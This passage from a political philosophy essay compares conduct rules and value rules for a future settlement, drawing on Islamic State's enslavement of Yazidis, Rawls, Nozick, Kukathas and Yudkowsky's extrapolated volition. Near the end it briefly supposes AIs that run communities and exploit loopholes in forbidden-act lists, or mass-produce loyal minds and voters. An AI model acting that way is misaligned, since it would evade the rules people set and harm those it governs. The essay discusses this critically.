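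The judges also convicted the couple of belonging to a foreign terrorist organisation, as TRIAL International notes. In Iraq, membership can be enough for a life sentence. Courts there sentenced seven more French nationals to life for membership in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iraq hands life terms to more French nationals over IS membership* (2026). A person who joined freely and knew about the slave markets would probably have been guilty under the Nuremberg test for membership too. But a conviction for membership alone doesn't establish what happened to any captive. Jan Ilhan Kizilhan, writing in Rudaw (2026), describes the Munich verdict as recognition of the survivors' suffering and a challenge to Iraq.

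These trials have reached very few of the people who bought, sold or guarded nearly 7,000 captives. In November 2026 survivors were still telling their stories to a "truth commission" in Berlin, among them Ardawan Abdi, whom the group locked up for seven months when he was 14 (AFP's *'I cannot forget'* (2026)). The German courts could try Taha al-J. because Greek authorities had captured and extradited him, and the Munich couple because they had moved to Bavaria. While Islamic State held Raqqa, no judge could reach a slave owner who stayed there until armies took the territory. Under a settlement that relied on trials alone, slaves would remain enslaved until their owners travelled somewhere they could be arrested.

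### Admitted in form, excluded in effect

Suppose a settlement adopts a conduct rule, and a few thousand people still believe a godly state must enslave captured polytheists. They can claim a share on the same terms as everyone else. They may pray, raise their children in the faith and write treatises on the law of captives, as long as they stop short of incitement and never take a captive. Islamic State's doctrine, as the group practised it, would have no place in the future, and its adherents could fairly complain that the drafters had excluded it while claiming to admit everyone.

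The formal admission is still worth something to such a believer. *Dabiq*'s charge of apostasy applied to Muslims who denied or mocked the lawfulness of slavery, and a conduct rule requires him to do neither. He can obey it because he has no choice and still believe that God permits what the settlement forbids, much as the Latter-day Saints stopped marrying plural wives without calling the revelation false. If the drafters demanded an oath that slavery is wrong, he would have to commit what he regards as apostasy.

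Some adherents would reject even those terms. A writer in *Dabiq*, using a woman's name, scorned Muslim "quasi men" who live among unbelievers and regard sex with a slave as rape. But the fighters who risked execution to sell captives back to their families were evidently less strict, and people like them might give up slavery for a secure share of the future. The drafters should make that offer before anyone has captives to trade, because ransoms freed many Yazidis but also made kidnapping profitable.

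Someone who wants there to be no Yazidis would have to live beside them if admitted on these terms. The limits on defences and the inspections that would restrain any group matter most for him, because he would obey only as long as he had to.

A Yazidi survivor may see formally admitting Islamic State's believers to a share of the future as a technicality that favours her enemies. The man who bought her would forfeit his share for what he did, so she objects to giving shares to his fellow believers who have not yet harmed anyone. Her fear of them is reasonable after what happened in 2014. Excluding them might protect her by keeping resources out of their hands, but only if officials could identify them and exclusion did not leave them angrier and still capable of violence.

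If a rule excluded value systems that endorse slavery, other Muslims would have to satisfy officials that they read their scripture in the approved way, because of Islamic State, a group that called them apostates. They would not have to explain their beliefs to anyone if the rule only prohibited the act of enslavement.

Some Yazidis may themselves have come to share Islamic State's beliefs. The group took boys from their mothers at seven, forbade any mention of their religion and beat them if they failed to memorise verses. A commander told one boy to kill his father if he saw him and his father was still a Yazidi. If a boy like that grew up believing what his captors taught him, officials applying a value rule would deny him a share of the future for holding the beliefs of the group that destroyed his family. Under a conduct rule, he would answer only for what he had done, and a court could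 consider that he was a captive child when he did it.

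## Rawls's Law of Peoples: admitting societies by how they behave

Islamic State would have failed almost any test for joining a peaceful international order. A harder case is a society that keeps no slaves and massacres nobody, but has a state religion and reserves its highest offices for believers. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal democracies should accept such a society as an equal. Most of his conditions for acceptance are close to the peremptory norms, but some concern a society's institutions, and one concerns what its officials believe.

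### Five kinds of society

Rawls sorted societies into five kinds. Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies. Decent peoples need not be democracies, but they are peaceful, respect human rights and consult their members. Outlaw states refuse to follow the common rules, either by going to war for their own advantage or by violating human rights at home. Burdened societies face conditions so unfavourable that they struggle to build good institutions without help. Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions. Huseby explains that only liberal and decent peoples qualify for Rawls's Society of Peoples.

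Members of this society must tolerate one another. For Rawls, this meant that a liberal democracy may not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a decent people change its ways, and must also treat it as an equal member in good standing. He defended these terms with a thought experiment called the original position, in which representatives choose rules without knowing, for example, how large or rich their own people is. He argued that liberal and decent peoples would choose the same rules. They would agree to keep their treaties, fight only in self-defence and honour human rights.

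Rawls's list of human rights is much shorter than the list of rights in a democracy. It covers life (including subsistence and security), liberty (including freedom from slavery and serfdom), personal property, and treating like cases alike. Everyone must have some liberty of conscience, but it need not be equal. Elsewhere he added the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. In a footnote he accepted Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, subject to questions of interpretation, along with the rights covered by the special conventions on genocide (1948) and apartheid (1973). That range leaves out the next articles of the Declaration, which cover free expression, free assembly and taking part in government.

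Each of the eight norms on the International Law Commission's list has some counterpart in this scheme. Rawls also protects conscience, subsistence and personal property, which are not on the Commission's list. *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples* (Katzer 2022) argues that self-determination best explains Rawls's list, but finds serious difficulties in that reasoning. One is whether outsiders may always use coercion against a state that violates the rights on it.

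Rawls's category of benevolent absolutisms shows that he had two thresholds. A society that honours human rights and attacks nobody may defend itself, and outsiders are not justified in forcing it to change. To become a full member, it must also give its people a say in political decisions. A conduct rule corresponds to the lower threshold. Drafters of a settlement could grant a share to every group that refrains from the prohibited acts, and reserve a say over the common rules for groups that also consult their members.

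### Kazanistan and the harmless slaveholders

Rawls invented a Muslim country called Kazanistan to show that a decent people is conceivable. Only Muslims may hold its highest political and judicial offices, but members of other religions can practise without fear and reach high command in the army. Its theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual duty, and its rulers have never sought an empire. Rawls cited the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent.

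The people of Kazanistan are represented as members of groups, not as individual voters. Each group has a representative body that must include some of the group's members. The rulers must consult all these bodies before deciding. Officials must answer objections on their merits and may not dismiss critics as incompetent, and critics who dislike the answer may protest again. In the story, such protests have led to important reforms in women's rights.

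Rawls called something like Kazanistan the best that people can "realistically—and coherently—hope for". *From Utopia to Kazanistan* (Tasioulas 2002) rejects this view as defeatist.

Rawls also imagined a developed society resembling the Aztecs. It is harmless to its neighbours, but it holds its lower class as slaves and keeps the younger ones for human sacrifice. He thought other peoples should first try to persuade it that it can't take part in international cooperation, which would benefit it, while it practises slavery and human sacrifice. If the offences were egregious and sanctions failed, he would have allowed armed intervention.

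Rawls did not require anyone to decide whether the sun needs blood. If the priests found a substitute for their human victims and the masters freed their slaves, they could keep their theology, and outsiders would no longer have grounds to intervene. In this respect his standard is a rule about conduct. He applied it to a society that threatened only its own members, as might also be true of a group living on its own share of the future.

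### What officials must believe

The bans on aggression, slavery and mass murder concern conduct. Other conditions concern institutions. A decent people must have the consultations, courts that hear objections, and a legal system that imposes real moral duties on everyone in the territory, not just commands backed by force. It must also allow and assist emigration. Rawls explained the condition that its ruling doctrine not be "fully unreasonable" mainly by what the doctrine must permit, such as enough religious freedom that no faith is persecuted, although the condition sounds like a test of belief.

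The only condition directly about belief is that judges and other officials must have a "sincere and not unreasonable belief" that an idea of the common good guides their law. Rawls adapted this condition from the legal philosopher Philip Soper. It applies to officials, whatever ordinary members think, and officials show their belief by defending the law in public, especially in court. Rawls thought officials could not reasonably believe that their law served everyone while it systematically violated human rights. Islamic State's jurists would therefore have failed this test even if they were sincere about the Yazidis.

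It is unclear how much the sincerity condition adds. Suppose two countries have identical laws, courts and consultations, but in one of them the judges privately regard the system as a sham that keeps the peace. Only the other country is decent by Rawls's standard, although the judges in both treat people equally well. Rawls could reply that cynical judges will stop behaving well once it goes against their interests. That may be true, but it is a prediction about conduct, and outsiders would have great trouble checking what the judges believe. Drafters of a settlement would do better to require officials to give public reasons for their decisions and leave sincerity out of the rule.

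### The intolerant sect

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) considered a similar problem within a single country. He imagined a religious sect that would deny liberty to everyone else if it had the power. He thought the sect would have no right to complain if others suppressed it, because people have a right to complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves.

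Citizens have a duty to uphold a just constitution even when some of their neighbours reject it, so a sect's intolerance does not by itself entitle them to suppress it. They can force the sect to respect other people's liberty at any time, but they may restrict the sect's own liberty only when they believe, "sincerely and with reason", that their security and free institutions are in danger. The German courts' requirement that a party have some chance of success is a similar legal condition.

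Rawls relied on the psychological claim that people who benefit from a just constitution tend to become loyal to it, so a small sect would probably soften before it could do harm. He admitted that this might fail if the sect were very strong from the start or grew too fast for its members to change, and he called that a practical dilemma that philosophy alone can't resolve. His answer is honest, but it leaves out the case that most worries people who favour a value rule.

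### Unreasonable doctrines and Quong's argument

In his later work, Rawls called a doctrine unreasonable if it rejects the essentials of constitutional democracy. In *Political Liberalism*, he held that how far a society tolerates such doctrines depends on the society's principles of justice and "the kinds of actions they permit" (Rawls 2005). He also described containing them as a practical task, like containing war or disease, but never worked out a separate theory of containment. In the essay on public reason printed with *The Law of Peoples*, he denied that reasonable and unreasonable doctrines need different accounts of toleration, which is about as clear a statement of a conduct rule as he ever made.

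On this theory, however, a law is legitimate if its supporters can defend it with reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept, even if those reasons wouldn't satisfy people with unreasonable doctrines. A theocrat, for example, has the same freedom of worship as everyone else, but his rejection of democracy doesn't count as an objection to the rules. A settlement could likewise give people who believe in slavery a share without letting that belief influence the common rules.

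Theories of this kind commonly require the state to justify coercion with reasons accessible to all citizens. Van Schoelandt (2014) discusses a difficulty with this requirement in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*. If "all" includes deeply illiberal people, the state may be unable to justify stopping them from violating other people's basic rights.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong, who defends a version of political liberalism, avoids this difficulty by defining reasonable people as those who share an ideal of society as fair cooperation between free and equal persons. He goes further than Rawls in limiting what everyone else may do, arguing that people have no protected right to do things whose aim is fundamentally at odds with that cooperation. His example, in 3:16's *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, is a march by neo-Nazis who claim that some citizens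 lack equal standing. He compares a right to march for that purpose with a right to steal on the ground that the owners' interests don't matter.

On Quong's view, neo-Nazis keep their rights as citizens, including the rights to own a house, see a doctor and get a fair trial, but they have no right to pursue that particular aim. Two marches could therefore follow the same route, equally peacefully, and only one would have protection. The rule applies to acts but classifies them by the values they serve.

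The comparison with theft is weaker than it looks. A peaceful march takes away nobody's legal standing, even if its message is that some people should have less of it, whereas theft deprives the owner of property whatever the thief believes. If marchers intimidate people, a conduct rule can cover the intimidation. Quong therefore needs a further reason to treat the message itself as a wrong comparable to theft. He also defends preventive containment, in which the state acts to stop unreasonable ideas from spreading. Pennanen (2015), in *Political liberalism and the preventive containment of unreasonable beliefs and behavior*, raises significant worries about his case for it.

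A community might want to live on its own share by a doctrine of unequal standing, with a hereditary priesthood or a council closed to women, without committing any prohibited act. Under Quong's principle, nobody has a right to pursue such aims, so others in the settlement could forbid the community to live this way. Only broadly liberal communities could then use their shares as they saw fit.

### Dissenters inside a decent people

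A woman in Kazanistan who left Islam would be legally barred from running the government, but under Rawls's standard liberal governments would still treat her country as a member in good standing. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan and the legal theorist Fernando Tesón object that this standard respects peoples at the expense of the individuals in them. Tan also argues that Rawls was inconsistent, because within a democracy his theory tolerates illiberal religions but not an illiberal constitution, yet abroad it tolerates both. If a European state banned a party for campaigning for Kazanistan's constitution, the European Court of Human Rights might well uphold the ban, as it did with Turkey's Refah Party.

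According to Audard, cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess make the opposite complaint, that the standard applies liberal ideas to the whole world.

Rawls answered the first group mostly by appealing to respect. He argued that if liberal peoples punished all nonliberal societies, they would wound the self-respect of those societies' members and cause lasting bitterness. He thought a people treated with respect is more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions and reform itself. He added that groups can be equals even if they are organized differently inside. For example, a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on equal terms, although only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy.

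The example of the churches doesn't settle much, because a Catholic who objects to the hierarchy can leave the Church without leaving her country. The hope of reform is a better argument, but dissent in a decent people has to stay "within the basic framework" of the society's idea of justice. A woman who says the state has misapplied its religion is entitled to an answer, but she may not be entitled to one if she says the state should have no religion. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, calls the toleration of such peoples controversial and the human rights doctrine behind it minimalist.

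The case for admitting hierarchical societies depends largely on whether real ones could behave like Kazanistan. Rawls granted that full democratic rights might be necessary to prevent violations of human rights. He wrote that the case for liberal democracy would be made if history showed that hierarchical regimes were nearly always oppressive. In that case, a settlement that banned only the gravest acts would have to monitor undemocratic communities very closely or require democracy as a safeguard.

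The critics are right that a short list of forbidden acts leaves dissenters with much less than a democracy would give them. A settlement that used such a list would have the same fault, probably in a worse form. Kazanistan has liberal neighbours, trade and visitors, which all help its reformers. A community on a remote share might have none of these, so drafters counting on reform from within would have to guarantee some contact with outsiders.

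### A truce or a conviction

Rawls distinguished two ways an arrangement can last. In a *modus vivendi*, or truce, each side complies because it is not strong enough to do better. Catholics and Protestants tolerated one another on these terms in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and either would have imposed its faith if it had won. An arrangement is "stable for the right reasons" when the parties believe in it, so they keep complying after the balance of power changes.

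He also described a less obvious form of conditional loyalty. A group may accept a constitution that protects everyone, but only while its own doctrine is not losing followers. In a settlement, a community that does not want to conquer anyone could turn against the rules once its young people started to leave.

The parties can believe in the same arrangement for different reasons. Rawls's example is the legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who argues that Muhammad's earlier teachings, from Mecca, are the fundamental message of Islam, and that the later ones, from Medina, suited the conditions of the seventh century. On his reading, Islamic law supports constitutional democracy and the equality of men and women. A secular democrat would support the same principles without relying on the Quran, and neither would have to accept the other's argument.

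Some doctrines offer no such route. Rawls thought that expansionist societies could accept the common rules only as a truce, and that people who hold unreasonable doctrines could obey a democratic constitution only on the same basis. Following the French theorist Raymond Aron, he also held that one strong expansionist state is enough to restart the cycle of war.

A settlement can last without every group believing in it. A group that complies only because it is weak will keep complying while it is weak, so the others can live beside it if they can keep it weak. That is difficult over long periods. If two groups began with equal shares and one grew one percentage point faster each year, it would be twice as large as the other after about 70 years. The settlement would need limits on military power that held however rich a group became, and enforcers who believed in the rules. If the enforcers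 also complied only because they were weak, nobody would uphold the settlement once they became strong enough to ignore it.

People who keep a truce can also come to believe in it. Rawls thought that peoples who see one another keep the rules for long enough come to trust one another and then to value the rules themselves. He compared this to religious toleration, which people accepted slowly and at first reluctantly. Similarly, the Latter-day Saints gave up polygamy under pressure, and their church now teaches monogamy as God's standing law. But this kind of learning takes place among people who deal with one another. A sect with a murderous final goal that raised its children alone on its own territory could keep a truce for centuries without coming any closer to believing in it.

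## Nozick's framework of many communities: victims inside the border

Rawls would have given a society full membership only if it consulted its people, heard their objections in court and let them emigrate. His Harvard colleague Robert Nozick had earlier set far fewer conditions. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people should be free to found any community they like, as long as nobody has to join it or stay in it. This is closer to a pure conduct rule than anything in Rawls. Whether it protects people depends largely on whether those mistreated by a community can leave.

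### Worlds that people can leave

Nozick began with a thought experiment in which you can imagine a world into existence and fill it with whatever inhabitants you like, but each of them can do the same and leave your world for their own. If you made yourself an absolute monarch and exploited everyone, your subjects would move to a world just like yours but without you. A world lasts only if no group of its inhabitants would all do better by seceding. Nozick called a world that some inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin", after the city whose communist rulers built a wall to keep people in.

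These worlds would compete for members much as firms compete for workers. None would admit a person who took more from the others than he contributed, and rival worlds would raise their offers to attract anyone useful. In the simplest version of the model, each person therefore receives what his presence is worth to the others. A tyrant takes more from his subjects than he contributes, so he ends up alone.

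Nozick's framework is a society of many communities that people can leave when they wish and enter if the members will have them. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. A community could ban books, regulate sex or abolish private property within its own borders, and it would not have to exempt members who objected. Nozick thought that a libertarian framework might contain no libertarian communities.

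Nozick argued that people differ too much for one way of life to suit everyone, and challenged readers to describe the society that would be best for Moses, Picasso, Hugh Hefner and the readers' own parents. Even if one society were best for all of them, he doubted that anyone could design it in advance. He thought people would do better to try out many communities and abandon the bad ones, a process he called a filter device. Under a value rule, officials would have to reject some communities before anyone had lived in them.

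### The utopian who cannot be satisfied

Nozick classified utopians by how they want their vision to spread. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for whoever chooses it. Missionary utopians hope that everyone will join, but only freely. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone to join. Existential and missionary utopians can support the framework, but Nozick admitted that imperialistic utopians will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. He accepted that it can't satisfy everybody, especially people who are satisfied only if someone else is not.

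The imperialist is the clearest case of someone whose core commitment is to forbidden conduct. A priest who believes in human sacrifice might accept a substitute for the victim, but the imperialist wants other people to submit, and any substitute would leave them free. He can have a community of volunteers who live exactly as he thinks everyone should, but it can't include anyone who is unwilling.

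Nozick also described how an imperialist might reason that his pattern of life is best even for corrupt people, but that they will never choose it and nothing will cure them, so someone must impose it on them forever. Nozick replied that people who would silence and coerce the corrupt are themselves "so obviously fallible" that few will choose to give them the power. That gives everyone else a good reason to refuse, but it will not persuade an imperialist who is sure he is right.

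Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, revisits Nozick's framework for a world with advanced AI and suggests that expansionist cultures might accept a secure territory because something is better than nothing, although they might also be lying. A territory full of converts is worth something to a person who thinks each convert improves the world, but very little to one who cannot bear that a single unbeliever exists.

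Nozick's classification leaves out a tyrant who wants 500 slaves on one island and has no interest in the rest of the world, because he is not trying to force everyone into one pattern of community. The framework would forbid him to capture people. But if his slaves came willingly, or grew up on the island knowing nothing else, their main protection would be their right to leave.

### Islands in a liberal sea

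In *The liberal archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) made freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. As the review *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) explains his metaphor, society is the sea and its associations are islands. The society is liberal because people may form islands and move between them, even if life on some islands is illiberal. Most liberals would agree that members must be free to leave, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking this is enough. He would tolerate communities that enforce arranged marriages, leave children illiterate or refuse them conventional medical care.

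Kukathas's main concern is conscience. Suppose a religious group confines women to the home. According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas holds that a state that ended the practice would violate the consciences of members who want to continue it. He holds that women who reject the practice need not act against their own consciences as long as they can leave. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim but argue that his theory does not protect conscience adequately. One difficulty is that a woman may believe in her religion and still object to her confinement, which she can escape only by leaving the community in which she practises her faith.

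The American blogger Scott Alexander gave the central authority more duties in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. The colonies share a government, UniGov, whose army crushes any community that invades another. UniGov also stops harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions, and prevents communities from broadcasting unwelcome media at one another. It flies out anyone who wants to leave, for free, and destroys any community that tries to hold them.

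Alexander accepts that his principles, which restrict conduct rather than belief, would allow white separatists a community of their own, though most people find their creed repugnant. This may permit more than the peremptory norms do, because the International Law Commission's list of those norms includes the ban on racial discrimination. Drafters who adopted the list would have to decide whether an island reserved for one race breaches that ban, even if nobody outside wants to move there.

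### What it costs to leave

Alexander himself doubts that exit works well in practice. Americans can move to any of fifty states, with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few do so for political reasons, because their property, friends, families and jobs are already where they live. Nozick also saw this problem, and wrote that "don't join" is a more forceful answer to a critic than "leave", since a member may have spent most of a lifetime in the community. He suggested that people joining a community could insist on a contract that compensated them if the community later changed its character, and that they could use the money to leave. This would help only those who joined as adults and had enough bargaining power to get such a contract.

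The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) she called for "realistic" rights of exit. Girls in strongly patriarchal groups tend to get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn early to defer to their families. *Multiculturalism and Feminism* retells her example of a 17-year-old whose parents had arranged a marriage that would stop her from finishing high school. The girl said their decision had "messed up" her plans, but bristled when a teacher suggested she might resist. A formal right to leave was no use to her, even though nobody had locked her in.

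Other liberals would set stricter terms. According to Parekh in *Varied Moral World*, Will Kymlicka asks minority communities to respect basic liberties and treat the sexes equally. Okin sympathised with this approach but thought it did not go far enough, partly because so much discrimination takes place inside families, where formal rules have little effect.

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, asked in *Culture and Equality* (2001) what losses a community may fairly impose on people who leave. A Catholic who leaves the Church loses its sacraments, and no state can replace them. Her old friends are also free to drop her. But Barry thought the state should step in if she would also lose her job or livelihood by leaving. A settlement could apply his view by letting each departing member take a portion of the community's share.

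Shunning can do as much damage as poverty. *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a private association that ostracises one family, along with any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is only choosing whom to associate with, but together they could maintain something like apartheid. Barry's distinction does little to protect such a family if every neighbour, shopkeeper and employer takes part.

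Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension. His main reply to critics like her and Barry is that a central authority strong enough to make every community treat its members well could also impose its own mistakes on all of them, leaving people with no other community to move to. He would rather risk many small tyrannies than one large one. Utah's history gives him some support, since Congress's campaign against polygamy took the vote even from women who weren't involved in it.

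But someone has to enforce the right to leave as well. Removing one girl from a well-armed community that wants to keep her may take as much force as changing how the community treats her. An authority that enforced only the right to leave would have a narrower mandate than one that also regulated how communities treat their members, but it might need nearly as large an army. Nozick had no special proposal for controlling such an authority and deferred to the standard literature on checks and balances. Dispersing power among communities also does little for someone whose community will not release her, because that community still has complete power over her.

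Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that scholars see a stark choice between exit and state intervention because they overlook the state's role in making women and girls vulnerable. Utah's ban on polygamy seems to be an example, because it deterred abuse victims from going to the police. The enforcers of a settlement could help some victims simply by making it safe for them to ask for help.

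### Children who never agreed to join

A child has made no contract with the community she is born into. Nozick raised a conflict over what children should learn but did not resolve it. He wrote that children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but that a community might not want its young people to know about "a community of great sexual freedom" a hundred miles away.

Alexander's UniGov would enforce strict laws on child-rearing. Every child would also take a class from a UniGov representative, who would describe the other communities and explain how to ask to leave. The class is an exception to his rule that each community decides how much outside information to allow in. A sect that kept out all outside books and broadcasts would probably see the class as the most dangerous thing UniGov did.

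The class might help a girl of 15, but it would not help a four-year-old whose parents beat him or a baby whose parents refuse to call a doctor. The right to leave cannot be the main protection for young children, so someone has to forbid particular acts against them and check that adults obey.

Alexander doesn't specify how strict these laws should be. If they cover only violence and neglect, parents can still teach a child that she will burn in hell for leaving. If they also require children to grow up willing to question their parents' beliefs, a doctrine that demands unquestioning obedience could hardly outlast its first generation. For that doctrine, a rule about conduct would have become a rule about values. The class is a reasonable compromise because parents remain free to tell their children that everything in it is false.

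### Members who cannot want to leave

Nozick noticed a loophole in his thought experiment. The creator of an imagined world could give it inhabitants who want above all to live there, "even though in it they are abject slaves", and so would never leave. Nozick therefore stipulated that the creator may not imagine people in such a way that it logically follows that they most want to live in that world. Nor may the creator give them a past that he knows will cause them to want this. The second restriction covers only known effects because, Nozick reasoned, the creator can't exploit an effect he doesn't know will follow.

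Nozick needed this stipulation only for his model. The first difference he listed between the model and the real world was that we cannot create all the people we would like to exist. That difference may shrink. Ramsahoye suggests that states with advanced AI could create members whose values suit them, removing even the desire to leave. If that happened, Nozick's stipulation would have to become an actual law.

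A law against designing minds to stay loyal to their community would be hard to write. Most parents hope that their children will share their way of life and raise them accordingly, so a ban on encouraging loyalty would forbid much of ordinary upbringing. Nozick's test of knowledge helps a little, because a designer who adjusts a mind until it never wants to leave knows what he has done, while parents can only hope. But a designer could also produce a thousand minds at random and copy only the ones that stayed. Inspectors might do better to investigate any large community that nobody ever wants to leave, although such a community might just be very pleasant.

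Designing members to be loyal would also undermine Nozick's argument for the framework. He expected bad communities to lose their members and good ones to grow. If a community can create members who are certain to stay, its survival is no longer evidence that life there is good.

Adults might also sign away the right to leave. Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he noted that other writers disagree. His view conflicts with the peremptory norms. The 1926 definition of slavery makes no exception for consent, so a settlement that used it would forbid Nozick's contract. That is the better rule, because outsiders could not easily distinguish a willing slave from one who had learned to call himself willing. Even on Nozick's view, such contracts would not bind the next generation. If every adult signed one, he wrote, the framework would operate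 again once others came of age.

### Beings a community makes for itself

A community might create beings in order to mistreat them, and argue that these beings are still better off than if they had never existed. Nozick rejected this defence in an earlier chapter. He imagined a couple who have reached a legal limit on children and want one more, whom they will sacrifice at the age of three. They point out that three years of life are better than none. Nozick replied that anyone who exists has claims on other people, including his creators, even if they created him only to violate those claims.

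So a community could not excuse slavery by pointing out that it had created the people it enslaved. Contented slaves are a harder case. Nozick asked whether it would be all right to use genetic engineering to breed "natural slaves who would be contented with their lots", and left the question unanswered. A right to leave does not protect people who will never want to use it. A ban on owning people would protect them better, because owning them would violate the ban no matter how they felt.

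But such a ban covers only beings that count as people. Nozick's model gives rights to "rational" creatures. He meant creatures with whatever properties give human beings their full rights, but he did not say what those properties are. He thought animals might have claims too, though probably weaker ones. A community that built artificial workers would have a strong incentive to class them with animals or tools. The problem would be worst where one person ruled a territory through an AI, since that person might have created everyone else in it.

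If a rule prohibits only acts, officials don't have to judge value systems, but they still have to judge which beings can be victims. They could avoid disputes over which beings count as persons by banning acts that cause extreme suffering to any being able to feel it.

### Thin rules between planets

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future. They illustrate this with a future in space that somewhat resembles Nozick's framework. Humans and AIs live on a vast number of planets under a hierarchy of federations, and federations with wider reach impose weaker requirements. Large regions agree on little more than the ground rules for peaceful relations. Some planets are "relatively isolated" and govern themselves with little outside input.

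Goldstein and Salib would divide space into clear, medium-sized holdings, perhaps assigned to whoever arrives first, and let trade move resources to the people who value them most. They also expect AI to make bargaining much easier, which would help people harmed by a deal negotiate with those harming them. Easier bargaining would not help slaves on an isolated planet, who have no property to offer and no freedom to make a contract.

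They leave open what should happen when such a planet harms its own members. If every planet must have democracy and individual rights, a slaveholding planet breaks the rules, but so does a peaceful religious hierarchy like Rawls's Kazanistan. If the widest federation requires only peace, both are safe from interference. Drafters could distinguish the two by having the widest federation also ban the gravest abuses, such as slavery and torture, and leave everything else to the planets. The common rules would still be minimal, but the federation would need the power to enter a planet that had attacked nobody.

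Goldstein and Salib discuss the creation of new minds more specifically. AIs may be easy to copy and to tune to their makers' wishes, so someone could create enough voters to win an election. They consider remedies including a cap on AIs' share of the vote, limits on AI reproduction, random variation in new AIs' ideologies, and installing "basic liberal values". Random variation would also make it harder to build a population that never wants to leave. Requiring liberal values would be a value rule for minds that do not exist yet. It is easier to defend than denying living people a share, but it would prevent an illiberal community from passing its creed on intact to the minds it made.

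Ramsahoye addresses closed communities more directly, treating freedom to enter and leave as a minimum standard. If a regime invokes non-interference so that it can trap its members, Ramsahoye would allow targeted, non-violent intervention. But as Aaron Aggarwal points out in a section of the same essay, barriers that keep an aggressive culture out can also lock people in and cut them off from other ideas. If defences against expansionist cultures fail, Ramsahoye would exclude those cultures from the system or even eliminate them. Ramsahoye would also contain cultures with universalist "tendencies", a description that could fit Nozick's missionary utopians, who hope to convert everyone without using force. Under a conduct rule, enforcers would need evidence of force, or of preparations to use it, before they could act.

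Distance makes all of this harder. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) notes that a right of exit depends partly on the society a person would enter, and on Earth that society may be a bus ride away. A call for help from a planet orbiting the star nearest the sun would take more than four years to reach Earth, and rescuers would need at least as long to arrive. A child who asked for help at five would be at least thirteen before anyone came. The enforcers would therefore need inspectors and ships near every inhabited planet before anything went wrong, and some way to keep the inspectors loyal after generations of living beside the people they watch.

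## Personal utopias run by AI: rules on acts against a capable optimiser

Nozick assumed that people would run the communities in his framework. If powerful AIs ran them instead, a list of forbidden acts would have to hold against AIs much better at finding loopholes than the people who wrote it. The debate began in 2004 with a proposal that forbade no acts, and is now mainly about whether any list could hold.

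### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred by handing him box A.

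Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what all of humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and to act where those wishes agreed. A simple majority would not be enough, because a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could cancel a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

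Some murderous wishes might disappear in the process. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man out of hatred but explains that the man is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he felt less of it, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. An Islamic State recruiter might likewise drop his belief in slavery if he knew more and thought longer, but the proposal includes him even if he wouldn't.

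Yudkowsky had two main reasons for including everyone. He thought the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger say than anyone else, and he did not want to give people a motive to fight over the design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build such an AI and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice would stop an atheist American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were building it instead. He would ignore advice to obey the Quran. It would be more useful to tell him to distrust his present opinions and consult what the whole world would want on reflection, and he could give them the same advice. Each side could accept it in the hope that reflection would favour its own view.

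Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, notes that such an agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer. The proposal would count only people now alive, partly because they can withdraw their support if the designers leave them out. Animals and the dead would depend on the living to care about them. A commenter on the page objected that equal weights would drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, giving them a reason to fight. This weakens the argument that equal weights would keep the peace, though any other weighting would be hard to defend to the billions of people who lost by it.

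### Why Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights

Yudkowsky recognised that cruel or selfish people might win. If only 20 per cent of humanity turned out to care about fairness, the rest might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, and the people who voted for this rule would lose nothing by it. He called an outcome of this kind "a real possibility".

A correspondent, Christian Rovner, asked whether some rights should hold regardless of what the majority wanted. Yudkowsky replied that writing a bill of rights into the starting design would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, "I would get at least three Wrong". He was willing to let one person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but not edit the result. He also guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of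 rights anyway.

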